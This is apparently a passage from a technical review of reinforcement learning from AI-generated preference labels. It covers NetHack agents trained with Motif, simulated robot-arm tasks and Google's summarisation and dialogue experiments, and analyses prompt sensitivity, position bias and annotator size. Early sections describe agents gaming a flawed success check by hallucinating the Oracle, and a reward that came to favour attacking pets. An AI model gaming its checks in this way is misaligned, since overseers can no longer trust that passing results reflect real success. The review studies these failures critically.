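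It seems more likely that the intrinsic reward determined which route the agents discovered first. An agent that spends its early training killing monsters and eating corpses on the first level may run into a yellow mold and discover the trick by accident. If the reward draws the agent towards the stairs instead, it may meet the real Oracle first. The 500 points then reinforce whatever the agent did to get them. Klissarov and colleagues don't report how agents first succeeded, so this is a guess, but it could be checked against records of early training.

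### The flawed success check as a rival explanation

Besides being narrower, the Oracle task differs from the score task in that its success check could be fooled. If a narrow goal could be reached in only one way, rewording the prompt would change little except how often agents succeed. The flaw in the Oracle task's check gave agents a second, completely different way to pass it.

Klissarov and colleagues also built oracle-sober, a version without this flaw, in which finding the Oracle counts only if the agent is not hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still solved the task, though less often than before. The default prompt thus did not stop agents from going down the dungeon to find the real Oracle once the shortcut was gone. The researchers report no results for the reworded prompt on this version.

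| | Original success check | Hallucination excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | Agents hallucinate the Oracle on the first level | Agents find the real Oracle, with a lower success rate |
| Reworded prompt | Agents go down to find the real Oracle | No result reported |

The missing oracle-sober result would help decide between the two explanations. If narrow goals make agents sensitive to wording, the prompts should lead to clearly different success rates on that task too, whereas the difference should mostly disappear if the shortcut was responsible. The tasks of reaching the third or fourth dungeon level could also help, since they have strict success conditions and no known shortcut. Changes in the labels can affect agents on the third-level task, because the size of the annotator affected their success.

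None of these tests would need new annotations, because Klissarov and colleagues have released the labels, the code and the oracle-sober task. At the speed they report, a training run of two billion steps takes a little over a day on one graphics processor.

Two tasks and one rewording are too little evidence to settle the question. The shortcut seems the better explanation for now, because it accounts for the switch between two strategies, which a narrow goal alone does not. D'Oro argues more broadly in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* that engineers may hardly be able to predict whether a system of this kind will behave as intended. That is fair for the choice between the two strategies. But an engineer could have found the flaw in the success check by reading the code, and correcting the check is more reliable than searching for a wording that happens to work. Agents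 trained with the reworded prompt would still have been rewarded for hallucinating, and they might have discovered this with more training.

### Changing what the prompt asks for

Other prompts in the Motif experiments changed the content of the request, most simply by deleting the sentence about maximising the score. Klissarov and colleagues call the result a zero-knowledge prompt, although it lacks only the researchers' hints and still names NetHack and asks the annotator to recall the goal of the game. Agents trained on the resulting intrinsic reward alone still did well on the score task, which suggests that Llama 2 70B could identify good play without the hints. Restoring the sentence improved the agents' scores significantly.

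Unsurprisingly, agents score higher when the annotator knows that the score matters, but this result limits the narrow-goal explanation. Although the score task was robust to a change in phrasing, removing a single informative sentence had a clear effect.

The researchers then replaced the deleted sentence with instructions meant to produce three kinds of agents. The Gold Collector's prompt told the annotator to prefer agents that maximise their gold, and never to prefer agents that raise the score in other ways or go down the dungeon. The Descender and Monster Slayer prompts likewise told it to favour one activity and never the others. The resulting agents are compared with agents trained on labels from the zero-knowledge prompt, with 95% confidence intervals from five training runs.

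| Agent | Measure | Improvement | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | Gold collected | +106% | 64% to 157% |
| Descender | Dungeon level reached | +17% | 9% to 26% |
| Monster Slayer | Monsters killed | +150% | 140% to 161% |

All three instructions worked, but the one about descending had a much smaller effect, possibly because the zero-knowledge prompt already encouraged descent. In its sample answers, Llama 2 70B described the goal of NetHack as going down through the levels to find an amulet. The ban on fighting may also have held the Descender back, because characters become stronger by killing monsters and need that strength on deeper levels.

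The results also don't show whether the bans worked. Klissarov and colleagues measured each agent only on the activity that its prompt encouraged, so the Gold Collector may have fought as much as before. Zheng and colleagues' test with opposite goals is better evidence because it measured both gold and kills. But they also changed the worked examples in their prompts. A message about picking up five gold pieces was labeled helpful in the gold prompt and unhelpful in the combat prompt. These examples may have contributed as much as the instructions to the difference between the agents.

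To see how the instructions had changed the reward, Klissarov and colleagues looked for the messages that had risen furthest in its ranking compared with the zero-knowledge prompt. Many of the results make sense. For the Gold Collector, messages about finding small amounts of gold and hearing someone count money rose. Others are harder to interpret. The message "In what direction?", which appears when the agent tries to open a door, rose the most for both the Gold Collector and the Descender. The researchers interpret this as foresight by the annotator, because there may be gold or stairs behind a door. A message about the full moon bringing luck also rose for the Descender, but this error is probably harmless, since an agent can't make the moon full.

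### An instruction that reached the pet

As a side effect, one of the messages that rose furthest under the Monster Slayer's reward was "Really attack the little dog?", which the game displays before a player strikes a pet. Under the default prompt, messages about harming pets had been among the least preferred. Klissarov and colleagues attribute the change to the Monster Slayer prompt, which recommended combat in general and made no exception for pets.

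The median filter makes such a reversal more serious than it looks in a ranking. The filter had already removed the penalty for harming pets, so the instruction to prefer combat did not have to offset one. Once the message for harming a pet rises above the median, the agent earns a positive reward for doing it.

The researchers report how often other agents killed their pets, but not how often the Monster Slayer did. In principle, an agent could collect the reward for the question and then answer no, and the count filter limits what it can gain by triggering the question again. However, successful attacks produce their own messages, and "You hit" and "You miss" messages about other creatures had also risen, so a reward model could easily have generalized to reward attacks on pets.

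A better paraphrase of the instruction would not have prevented this, because the annotator appears to have followed the prompt correctly and any faithful rewording of "prefer combat" leaves out the same exception. A developer would have to add the exception to the prompt, and to do that they must either think of it in advance or inspect the reward before training. Inspection seems realistic here, since the problem was visible in the ranking of messages before any training.

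### How far one prompt can steer an agent

Gold, descent and combat are simple goals, because each corresponds to messages that an agent can collect in almost any situation. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov and colleagues tried Motif on harder goals, using one intrinsic reward per task and no reward from the game. Agents reached Delphi, the level where the Oracle lives, in 2% of attempts and the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon, in 9%. They never reached a town inside the Mines. The MaestroMotif method, which trains five skills on separate rewards and uses a program to switch between them, reached the same three places in 29%, 46% and 7.2% of attempts.

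Goals with several steps were harder still. One task was to find the Gnomish Mines, eat there after getting hungry, and only then go to Delphi. Motif never succeeded at it, and MaestroMotif did in about 8% of attempts. MaestroMotif also used a second language model to write the switching program, so the gap does not come from the prompts alone. Part of it comes from Motif's reward model, which gives a message the same value whatever has happened before. The count filter only reduces that value when the message repeats, so the reward cannot represent the order of the meal and the trip to Delphi, even if the prompt explains it.

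In the original Motif paper, Klissarov and colleagues suggested that mentioning the Oracle in the prompt could help agents on the oracle-sober task choose the right branch of the dungeon, and might raise their success rate considerably. The later result of 2% for Delphi is not encouraging, although the agents in that experiment had no game reward to reinforce a success.

### Telling steering from sensitivity

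Developers want the reward to depend on what the prompt asks for, not on how it is phrased. The system is steerable if an instruction to prefer gold makes agents collect more gold, but agents shouldn't change strategy because "description" was replaced with "message". Both effects are possible because the labels depend on the prompt's text, so making the annotator ignore the text would remove the steerability along with the unwanted sensitivity.

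To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to write each instruction in several ways and check whether results vary more between instructions than between paraphrases of the same instruction. The Motif experiments used only one phrasing for each instruction, so the intervals in the table above cover chance variation in training but not the effect of phrasing. The 150% increase in kills is probably too large to be an accident of wording, but the 17% increase in dungeon level could be one.

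The Oracle prompt added no instruction about stairs, but it led successful agents from the first level to the fifth or deeper, a far bigger change than the explicit instruction to descend produced. The two cases are not directly comparable, because the Oracle agents could also earn a large game reward. Even so, a developer can't judge the effect of an edit by how much it changes the prompt's meaning.

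Averaging the labels from several paraphrases of the prompt might help, much as averaging over both orders of a pair reduces position bias. Quirks specific to one phrasing would partly cancel out, leaving the effect of the shared instruction. Klissarov and colleagues did not try this, but it need not take more compute than their method. They estimate that Llama 2 70B takes about 72 GPU-hours to label 100,000 pairs, and Motif worked almost as well with 100,000 pairs as with 500,000. Labelling 100,000 pairs with five paraphrases would take about 360 GPU-hours, the same as labelling all 500,000 pairs once.

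## Robot control and other tasks with a known correct reward

A robot simulator tracks the position of every object, so it can calculate how far a drawer is open or how close a ball is to the goal. Researchers can therefore check each AI label against the simulator's own reward. Most of the experiments below use Meta-World, a set of tasks in which a simulated robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons or pushes things into place. These tasks have strict success conditions, like the Oracle task in NetHack, but none of the studies reports a shortcut like the hallucination trick. The tasks are therefore well suited to testing whether narrow goals make agents sensitive to the annotator and its prompt.

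The simulator's reward is also an imperfect standard. In the sweep-into task, the arm must sweep a cube into a hole, but the hand-written reward includes a term for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that agents trained on AI labels did better on this task than agents trained on labels computed from the hand-written reward. They suspect the grasping term is the reason. Some AI labels counted as errors in the figures below may therefore be sensible judgements.

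### Labels from pairs of images

RL-VLM-F uses a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, as its annotator. For six of seven tasks this was Gemini-Pro, a Google model from 2023. The first query gives the annotator two images from the agent's own training and asks what each one shows and whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal. A second query repeats the annotator's answers and asks it to choose the first image, the second image, or no clear difference. Only the description of the goal, such as "to open the drawer", changes between tasks. The system drops pairs with no clear difference, fits a reward model to the rest, and trains the agent on that reward alone. It continues to query the annotator about new images as the agent improves, up to 20,000 queries for each Meta-World task.

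Agents trained this way matched or beat agents trained on the simulator's labels on six of the seven tasks. Wang and colleagues give label accuracy only in charts, sorted by how much the two images differ in task progress. The annotator made fewer errors and declined to choose less often as the difference grew. Errors on close pairs do the agent little harm, since the two states are nearly equal.

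### Why early labels are the worst

Close pairs are most common at the start of training, when the agent can't do anything useful yet. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the annotator. They gave it text instead of images. The prompt states the goal, lists the coordinates of the gripper, object and target over ten time steps for each of two trajectories (short stretches of movement), and asks for an analysis followed by a verdict. In a first test on the button-press task, only 58.2% of the labels matched the simulator's, and the agent did poorly throughout training.

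In one of their sample queries, the gripper starts 0.36 units from the button and ends 0.39 units away, without touching it. When both trajectories are this bad, it isn't clear what would make one better. One may stay closer to the button while the other moves more smoothly. The simulator still ranks the trajectory with the larger total reward higher, however small the difference. A human rater would probably also disagree with that ranking often.

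Bad labels then lead to more bad labels, because they produce a poor reward, the agent learns little from it, and the next batch of trajectories is as hard to compare as the last. To break this cycle, Tu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write an imaginary trajectory that achieves the goal better than the preferred one, and added the two as a new labelled pair. The imaginary trajectory doesn't have to be physically possible, since only the reward model learns from it. Together with a check for position bias, this raised label accuracy on the button-press task to 72.3%. The annotator and the labelling prompt were the same, but the agent had improved, so its trajectories were easier to tell apart.

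Label accuracy therefore depends partly on the agent being trained. If two annotators each train their own agent and one annotator labels more accurately, it may have judged better from the start, or it may have had easier pairs to judge later.

### Discarding conflicting answers

To check for position bias, Tu and colleagues query the annotator twice, reversing the order of the trajectories the second time. They keep the label if both answers favour the same trajectory and otherwise discard the pair. The accuracy figures below come from separate training runs with and without the check, all of which included imaginary trajectories. The success rates are for the full method.

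| Task | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Pairs discarded | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 63.1% | 72.3% | 36.7% | 83.1% |
| Door Open | 60.1% | 65.2% | 37.9% | 89.5% |
| Door Unlock | 66.3% | 71.7% | 34.1% | Chart only |
| Handle Pull | 61.1% | 67.7% | 37.4% | 57.1% |

If the annotator names a winner both times and the answers conflict, exactly one of them is right. Accuracy on conflicting pairs is therefore 50%, no better than a coin toss. The accuracy of a single query is then

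0.5 × (share discarded) + (accuracy of kept labels) × (share kept).

For the button-press task, this gives 64%, close to the 63.1% in the table. The check removes pairs where the annotator's answers are uninformative, but more than a quarter of the remaining labels are wrong by the simulator's standard.

Tu and colleagues also tried keeping the conflicting pairs and marking them as ties. They concluded that discarding the pairs made reward learning more efficient, but they give no figures. They attribute this to the annotator hallucinating many labels early in training, and say that including the affected pairs harms the reward model.

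A tie teaches the reward model that the two trajectories are equally good, when the annotator only failed to tell them apart. If a share d of similar pairs becomes ties, and the other labels favour A with probability P, the average label is

(1 − d)P + d/2.

This is the formula for random flips with an error rate of d/2, so turning 36.7% of the pairs into ties shrinks the reward as much as flipping about 18% of the labels at random. With P = 0.9, the learned gap falls from 2.20 to 1.12. Early in training, when conflicts are probably more frequent, the reward could become almost flat. Discarding the pairs instead leaves the gap unchanged and only reduces the amount of data.

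Averaging the labels from both orders has the same drawback when the annotator gives only a verdict, because two conflicting verdicts average to a tie. If the annotator gives probabilities instead, the average can still show a slight preference.

When two states really are equally good, a tie is the correct label, and discarding it loses information. Motif kept ties, while RL-VLM-F and its follow-up, *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024), dropped pairs that the annotator couldn't choose between. An annotator may also fail to report its uncertainty. *DAPPER* (2025), a paper on learning robot skills from preferences, warns that vision-language models are often overconfident when choosing.

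### When position bias dominates

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, measured a much stronger position bias. They took 100 images per task from expert agents' runs and had a vision-language model compare all of them in both orders. On the Meta-World tasks, the 16-billion-parameter model Ovis2 chose the second image in at least 80% of its answers. Its accuracy was 54.7% on opening a window and 47.7% on opening a drawer, so it looks close to useless on both.

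According to the published counts, Ovis2 chose the first image only 639 times on the window task. Each pair with consistent answers includes exactly one such choice, so at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs, or 13%, would pass an order check. Conflicting pairs contribute one right and one wrong answer each, so any surplus of right answers must come from the consistent pairs. An overall accuracy of 54.7% is therefore possible only if at least 90% of the consistent labels are right. On the drawer task, the same calculation shows that at most 12% of the pairs would pass, and no more than about 40% of their labels can be right.

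An order check would therefore have given a small but good dataset for the window and a small, mostly wrong one for the drawer. The check can remove a preference for the second image, but it can't correct a consistent misreading of the scene. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the bright green drawer may have been unlike anything in the model's training data.

### Changing only the annotator

Few studies vary the annotator and keep everything else the same. Wang and colleagues did so on one task, folding a cloth, where agents did much better with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4V than with labels from Gemini-Pro. They suspect that cloth requires more complex visual reasoning. However, they had switched to GPT-4V because Gemini-Pro did poorly on this task, and a quota kept them from running GPT-4V on the others. The comparison therefore shows that changing the annotator can greatly improve results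 on a task where the first one did poorly, but not how much the choice matters on a typical task.

Tu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4o on the drawer task. Label accuracy and task success both rose, at about 20 times the price per token. But GPT-4o also wrote better imaginary trajectories, and removing the imaginary trajectories in another test made agents perform much worse. The better labels may therefore explain only part of the gain in task success.

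A stronger annotator may not make up for an unfavourable set-up. When Tu and colleagues ran RL-VLM-F on the drawer task with GPT-4o, the agent found the handle but almost never pulled the drawer open. Wang's team had solved the task with the older Gemini-Pro, but they had made the robot invisible in the images, started every attempt from the same position and allowed ten times as many queries.

In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) gave the annotator extra training instead of changing its size. They first prompted PaliGemma, a small Google model, to judge whether each image satisfied the task. Agents succeeded 72% of the time on Meta-World overall but only 15% on the sweep-into task. The researchers then trained PaliGemma on captions that GPT-4o had written for images of that task, and about 100 captions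 were enough to improve the agents greatly. The paper doesn't report label accuracy, so it isn't clear how many labels had to change to produce this improvement.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *VLM-AR3L*, testing ten models on 100 image pairs per task. The tasks ranged from robot control to Minecraft, a game in which players explore and build. The researchers then trained agents with labels from three of the models, keeping the rest of the method the same. The table shows the label accuracy of these three models on five of the ten tasks.

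| Annotator | Soccer | Drawer Open | Pass Water | Milk Cow | Shear Sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 84% | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 52% | 54% | 62% | 90% | 90% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 65% | 56% | 73% | 61% | 62% |

According to Chen and colleagues, the agents' performance broadly followed label accuracy. Gemini was the best annotator overall, but the much smaller Phi-3.5 beat it on two Minecraft tasks and was barely better than chance on two robot tasks. A developer who chose an annotator by average accuracy would not have picked the most accurate one for milking cows. Size was also a poor guide to accuracy among the other models. Gemma 3 12B scored exactly 50% on seven of the ten tasks, the score a model would get on this balanced test by always picking the same position.

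These annotators date from 2023 to 2025, and newer models probably read such images better. Recent work also addresses other questions. *SPEAR* (2026), for example, studies which pairs to send to an annotator that is expensive and may decline to answer.

### Changing only the prompt

Controlled changes to the prompt are even rarer. Wang and colleagues compared their two-stage prompt with a single query containing the same questions but requiring an immediate verdict. Agents did worse with the single query on three of four tasks. The wording is nearly identical, so the likely cause is that the annotator no longer wrote out an analysis first. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the value of reasoning than about sensitivity to phrasing.

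Klissarov and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt's content with Wordle, a game in which coloured hints show which letters of a guess are in the hidden word. They changed what the colours mean. With the original prompt, the learned reward then correlated very poorly with the true value of each position, which they estimated from a near-optimal strategy. The correlation recovered when they explained the new rules in the prompt. They did not train agents on these rewards.

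None of these studies paraphrased a prompt while keeping its content and reasoning steps the same. Tu's team told the annotator in its coordinate prompt that all coordinates lie between 0 and 1, but the sample data include negative ones. It would be worth testing how many labels, if any, would change if that sentence were corrected.

### How much label error a narrow goal tolerates

The robot experiments didn't include paraphrased prompts, so they can't confirm or refute the idea that narrow goals make agents sensitive to wording. They do show that agents can reach narrow goals even when many labels are wrong. In Tu's experiments, agents opened the door 89.5% of the time even though about a third of the labels didn't match the simulator's. On the handle task, the labels were slightly more accurate, but agents succeeded only 57.1% of the time.

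Müller and Kudenko also found only a loose relation between label accuracy and the usefulness of the learned reward. Much as Motif did, they added a reward learned from AI labels to a reward for success. Compared with the success reward alone, the added reward helped on the window task (54.7% label accuracy) and on opening a microwave (75.3%), but hurt on turning on a stove burner (70.2%) and on two other tasks (about 60%). They measured accuracy on images from expert runs and used a different annotator for the kitchen tasks, so these figures are only a rough guide to the accuracy of the labels that the agents learned from. Even so, good accuracy on a test set did not guarantee a useful reward.

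Their remedy changes how the agent uses the labels. Potential-based reward shaping, an older technique, pays the agent for moving to a better-rated state and charges it for moving back:

added reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Here Φ is the rating learned from the labels and γ is a discount factor, usually slightly below 1. An agent that goes back and forth between two states gains nothing overall, so it can't keep collecting reward from an overrated state as it could with an ordinary reward. In theory, labeling errors don't change the best policy, only how quickly the agent finds it.

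To test this, Müller and Kudenko replaced the annotator with a program that gave correct labels, then flipped a fixed share of them at random. They trained 20 agents on the door task at each level of accuracy. Agents learned noticeably faster when accuracy was 60% or higher. When every label was reversed, agents learned more slowly at first than those trained on the success reward alone but still overtook them, perhaps because even a wrong rating made them explore more.

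## Summaries and dialogue: annotator size and prompt style at Google

No simulator can calculate the quality of a summary or a chatbot's reply, so researchers who train language models on AI labels compare the labels with human choices and ask people which policy's outputs they prefer. Lee and colleagues did both in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023, final version 2024). They also varied the annotator's size and prompt, and tested how some of these changes affected the trained policy. All the annotators were from PaLM 2, a Google model family from 2023 that is long out of date, so the exact percentages may not hold for current models.

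### Three tasks and three model sizes

One task is to summarise Reddit posts. OpenAI had collected about 92,000 pairs of summaries, and a person had chosen the better one in each pair. The other two tasks each use more than 40,000 conversations published by Anthropic, in which a person picked either the more helpful or the less harmful of two replies.

Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 in three sizes: XS, S and L. The policy and the reward model were always XS, and the annotator was normally L. Their baseline was the policy before reinforcement learning. For summaries, this was a model trained to imitate the summaries in the Reddit data, and for dialogue, it was a model trained to follow instructions.

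| Human evaluation | AI labels | Human labels | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to baseline's | 71% | 73% | – |
| After length correction | 59% | 61% | – |
| Helpful reply preferred to baseline's | 63% | 64% | – |
| After length correction | 61% | 61% | – |
| Replies rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |

When raters compared the two trained policies directly, they had no significant preference on summaries (50%) or helpful replies (52%). The length correction is needed because raters tend to like longer texts, and the trained policies wrote summaries averaging 161 to 164 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the choice at equal lengths. On summaries, this removed more than half of the policies' lead over the baseline.

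Reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human choices less well than those trained on human labels, by 5.1 points on summaries, 8.2 on helpfulness and 2.4 on harmlessness. The test favours human labels, since they come from the same source as the held-out choices. Training on both kinds of label was no better than training on human labels alone.

The policies trained on human labels and on AI labels seemed to differ in style. Lee and colleagues noticed that the first sometimes invented plausible details, such as the writer's age, while the second sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind comparison on 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review, summarises the result as AI feedback matching human feedback at much lower cost, but adds that a biased or overconfident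 annotator can distort what the policy learns.

### How the prompt changed the labels

The base preamble for summaries tells the annotator it is an expert rater and asks which summary is better. The detailed preamble defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality in a paragraph each, then asks which summary best meets these criteria. Some prompts also include worked examples or a request for reasoning. Every label averages the annotator's probabilities over both orders of the two summaries.

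The table shows PaLM 2 L's label agreement with human choices on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Base, 1 example | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Base, 2 examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Base, reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, 1 example | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
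| Detailed, 2 examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, 8 examples | 69.8% | – | – |
| Detailed, reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, reasoning, 1 example | 77.4% | 67.4% | 69.9% |
| Detailed, reasoning, 2 examples | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

Adding reasoning to the base preamble gained 1.2 to 1.4 points on every task, but adding it to the detailed preamble gained at most 0.6. Without reasoning, the detailed preamble helped on summaries and made little difference on the other tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest that the annotator benefits more from a definition of a good summary because that is harder to define than a helpful or harmless reply.

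Worked examples helped only on harmlessness, and only without reasoning. One reason may be that the harmlessness prompt asked which reply was *more* harmful, and an example makes that question hard to misread. On summaries, Lee and colleagues tried ten random examples with the base preamble to check whether they had chosen a poor one. The best reached 76.1% agreement, the same as with no example. Eight examples lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%, even though the prompt still fitted within the model's input limit.

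Without that prompt, the range on each task is less than three points, and some of that is chance. If two prompts led to different labels on 10% of 3,500 pairs, a gap of about one point could easily be due to chance. The 1.9-point gap between the base prompt and the best prompt for summaries is probably real, but many of the smaller gaps in the table may not be. On harmlessness, the best prompt gained 2.7 points according to the table, although the paper's text gives 1.7, apparently by mistake.

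These totals also don't show how many labels changed. A gain of 1.9 points could mean that the better prompt corrected 1.9% of the labels and left the rest unchanged, or that it corrected 10% and introduced errors in another 8.1%. The two cases would give the reward model quite different data.

Lee and colleagues point out that 78% compares well with the 73% to 77% agreement between human raters that earlier researchers had estimated on the summary data. The comparison probably overrates the annotator, because the 78% comes only from pairs on which the human rater had expressed high confidence.

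### Averaging sampled reasoning made the labels worse

An annotator that reasons before giving a verdict can write many different rationales for the same pair. Self-consistency samples several of them and averages the resulting verdicts, in the hope that mistakes in single rationales cancel out. Lee and colleagues mostly used a single rationale, generated at temperature 0, where the model always writes its most probable next token. Higher temperatures make the text more random.

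| Rationales per order | Temperature | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

Using 32 queries per pair gave worse labels than using two. Lee and colleagues suspect that sampled rationales are lower in quality. In one example at temperature 1.0, the annotator praised a summary for mentioning that some kittens had a parasite called Giardia, though only the other summary named the parasite.

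Results with four rationales differed from those with 16 by no more than 0.4 points. If sampling only added random errors to each verdict, 16 rationales should have cancelled more of them than four. Random sampling seems instead to have shifted the average verdict, and more samples only estimate that shifted average more precisely. Averaging over several paraphrases of the prompt might still help, because the annotator could answer each paraphrase at temperature 0.

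Later work supports using probabilities but not asking for reasoning. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), weighting each possible verdict by its probability was more accurate than taking the most probable verdict in 92 of 120 cases. With this weighting, annotators that answered immediately beat those that reasoned first in 30 of 40 cases. The one or two points that PaLM 2 L gained from reasoning may therefore not generalize.

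### Larger annotators and position bias

With the detailed preamble and reasoning, label agreement on summaries rose from 62.7% for XS to 73.8% for S and 78.0% for L. Lee and colleagues chose this prompt because it worked best for L, so the smaller models might have done better with another. XS in particular may have been poor at writing rationales.

The researchers also counted how often an annotator preferred the same position after the two summaries swapped places. XS did so on 56% of pairs, S on 21% and L on 18%. In these cases, XS and S nearly always favoured the summary shown second, while L nearly always favoured the one shown first.

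A rough calculation shows how much of the size gap this bias could explain. If the labels on these position-bound pairs are no better than coin flips, like the conflicting answers in the robot experiments, XS's agreement on the other pairs would be (0.627 − 0.5 × 0.56) / 0.44, or about 79%.

| Annotator | Overall agreement | Position-bound pairs | Agreement on the rest, if those are coin flips | Agreement on the rest, if those are 60% correct |
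|---|---|---|---|---|
| XS | 62.7% | 56% | 79% | 66% |
| S | 73.8% | 21% | 80% | 77% |
| L | 78.0% | 18% | 84% | 82% |

Under the coin-flip assumption, XS would reach about 74% overall if only 18% of its pairs were position-bound, the same share as L. Position bias would then account for 11 of the 15.3 points between XS and L. It would explain nearly all of the gap between XS and S, but little of the gap between S and L.

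The coin-flip assumption is the weak point because it holds only when the annotator gives a verdict without probabilities. Lee and colleagues averaged probabilities across the two orders, which can still produce the right label. For example, an annotator might give the summary in the second position a probability of 0.95 when it is the better one and 0.70 when it is the worse one. The second position gets the higher probability both times, but the better summary's average is (0.95 + 0.30) / 2, or about 0.63, so the label is right.

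The last column of the table shows how much this matters. If 60% of the labels on position-bound pairs were correct, XS would agree with humans on only 66% of the rest, and reducing its bias to L's level would raise agreement by just over two points. In that case, XS's main problem would be that it judges summaries poorly in either order. Separate agreement rates for the two groups of pairs would decide between these readings, but Lee and colleagues don't report them.

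Even the coin-flip version makes XS look better than it is. An annotator probably chooses by position when it can't tell which summary is better, so the 44% of pairs on which XS was consistent are likely to be easy ones, while the 82% on which L was consistent must include harder ones. If so, position bias is partly caused by weak judgement and is not entirely a separate fault that a developer could remove.

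A later study complicates the link between size and position bias. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested newer annotators on 1,000 pairs from each of the same three tasks. They measured agreement with the human preference twice, once with the preferred text first and once with it second. An unbiased annotator would agree equally often in both orders. The table gives the absolute difference in percentage points, regardless of which position the model favoured.

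| Larger and smaller model | Summaries: larger | Summaries: smaller | Helpful: larger | Helpful: smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B and 7B | 27 | 9 | 6 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and 8B | 66 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Mistral 8x7B and 7B | 20 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 27B and 9B | 25 | 22 | 0 | 15 |

On helpfulness, the larger model of each family was less biased, as with PaLM 2. On summaries, the one task for which Lee and colleagues reported position bias, the larger model was more biased in all four families. Llama 3.1 70B must have chosen the second summary in both orders on at least 66% of pairs, a higher share than PaLM 2 XS. This measure captures only a net preference for one position, so it could miss biases that cancel out across pairs, but it can't exaggerate them. A developer can't assume that a larger annotator will be less affected by order, but the test is easy to run.

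### From the labels to the policies

Lee and colleagues tested whether the annotator's size affected the final summarisation policy by training one on labels from XS and comparing it with the baseline.

| Stage | Labels from XS | Labels from L | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | 62.7% | 78.0% | 15.3 points |
| Reward model's accuracy on human choices | 66.4% | 74.2% | 7.8 points |
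| Policy preferred to baseline | 68% | 71% | 3 points |
| Policy preferred to baseline, length corrected | 59% | 59% | 0 points |

The difference between 68% and 71% is not statistically significant (p = 0.07), which means that a gap at least this large would arise about 7% of the time if the two policies were equally good. Agreement and preference are measured in different units, so the shrinking differences in the table don't show exactly how much was lost at each stage. Still, an annotator that disagreed with people on more than a third of clear cases produced a policy that raters liked almost as much as the other policy.

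The reward model trained on XS's labels was more accurate than the labels themselves, even though label agreement was measured only on pairs where humans chose confidently. Some of XS's errors were therefore probably random and averaged out during training. Averaging XS's labels over both orders of the two responses would also help. On many pairs where XS picks the same position in both orders, this gives a soft label near 0.5, which can weaken the reward but hardly reverse it, even when label agreement counts that label as an error.

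The way the researchers chose the final policies is another possible reason. From each training run they took four versions with high reward, used a language model to estimate how often each beat the baseline, read a dozen examples themselves, and kept the best version. For the policy trained on XS's labels, this second AI judge and the human inspection could have filtered out any versions that XS's reward had made worse.

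The evaluation is also too noisy to detect such small differences. The standard recipe, with L as annotator and the best prompt, scored 71% against the baseline in the main experiment and 67% in the prompt experiment described below, so either the training or the ratings vary by more than the three points that separate XS from L. The length correction adds more noise. Policies trained on human labels scored 73% and 74% in two experiments, but 61% and 67% after correction. The equal corrected scores of 59% for XS and L are therefore weak evidence that the two policies were equally good.

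### A better prompt with a less accurate reward model

Lee and colleagues also trained two summarisation policies on labels from L, varying only the labelling prompt. They used the base prompt for one policy and a prompt combining the detailed preamble with reasoning for the other.

| | Base prompt | Detailed prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Reward model's accuracy on human choices | 77.9% | 74.2% |
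| Policy preferred to baseline | 63% | 67% |
| Policy preferred to baseline, length corrected | 59% | 63% |
| Preferred in direct comparison | 41% | 59% |
| Direct comparison, length corrected | 45% | 55% |

Raters preferred the policy from the prompt with higher label agreement, as Lee and colleagues had expected, but that prompt's reward model was 3.7 points less accurate on held-out human choices. A developer who used reward model accuracy to choose which policy to train would have chosen the one raters liked less.

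Label agreement and reward model accuracy both compare AI judgements with human ones, but on different pairs. The researchers measured agreement on a sample of the training data, restricted to confident human choices, and accuracy on held-out data. Both figures could be correct if the detailed prompt helped on clear cases and hurt on close ones. The two prompts also differ in both criteria and reasoning, so it's unclear from the results which of these improved the policy. Reasoning may push the label probabilities towards 0 or 1, which could change the reward even where the preferred summary stays the same.

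Measured against the baseline, the better prompt improved the policy by four points and the larger annotator by three, so their effects were about the same size. The better prompt raised agreement by 1.9 points, and the larger annotator raised it by 15.3. The policy trained with the better prompt was also preferred 59% of the time over the one trained with the other prompt. That figure comes from comparing the two policies directly, not from comparing each with the baseline, so it doesn't show that the prompt matters more than the annotator's size.

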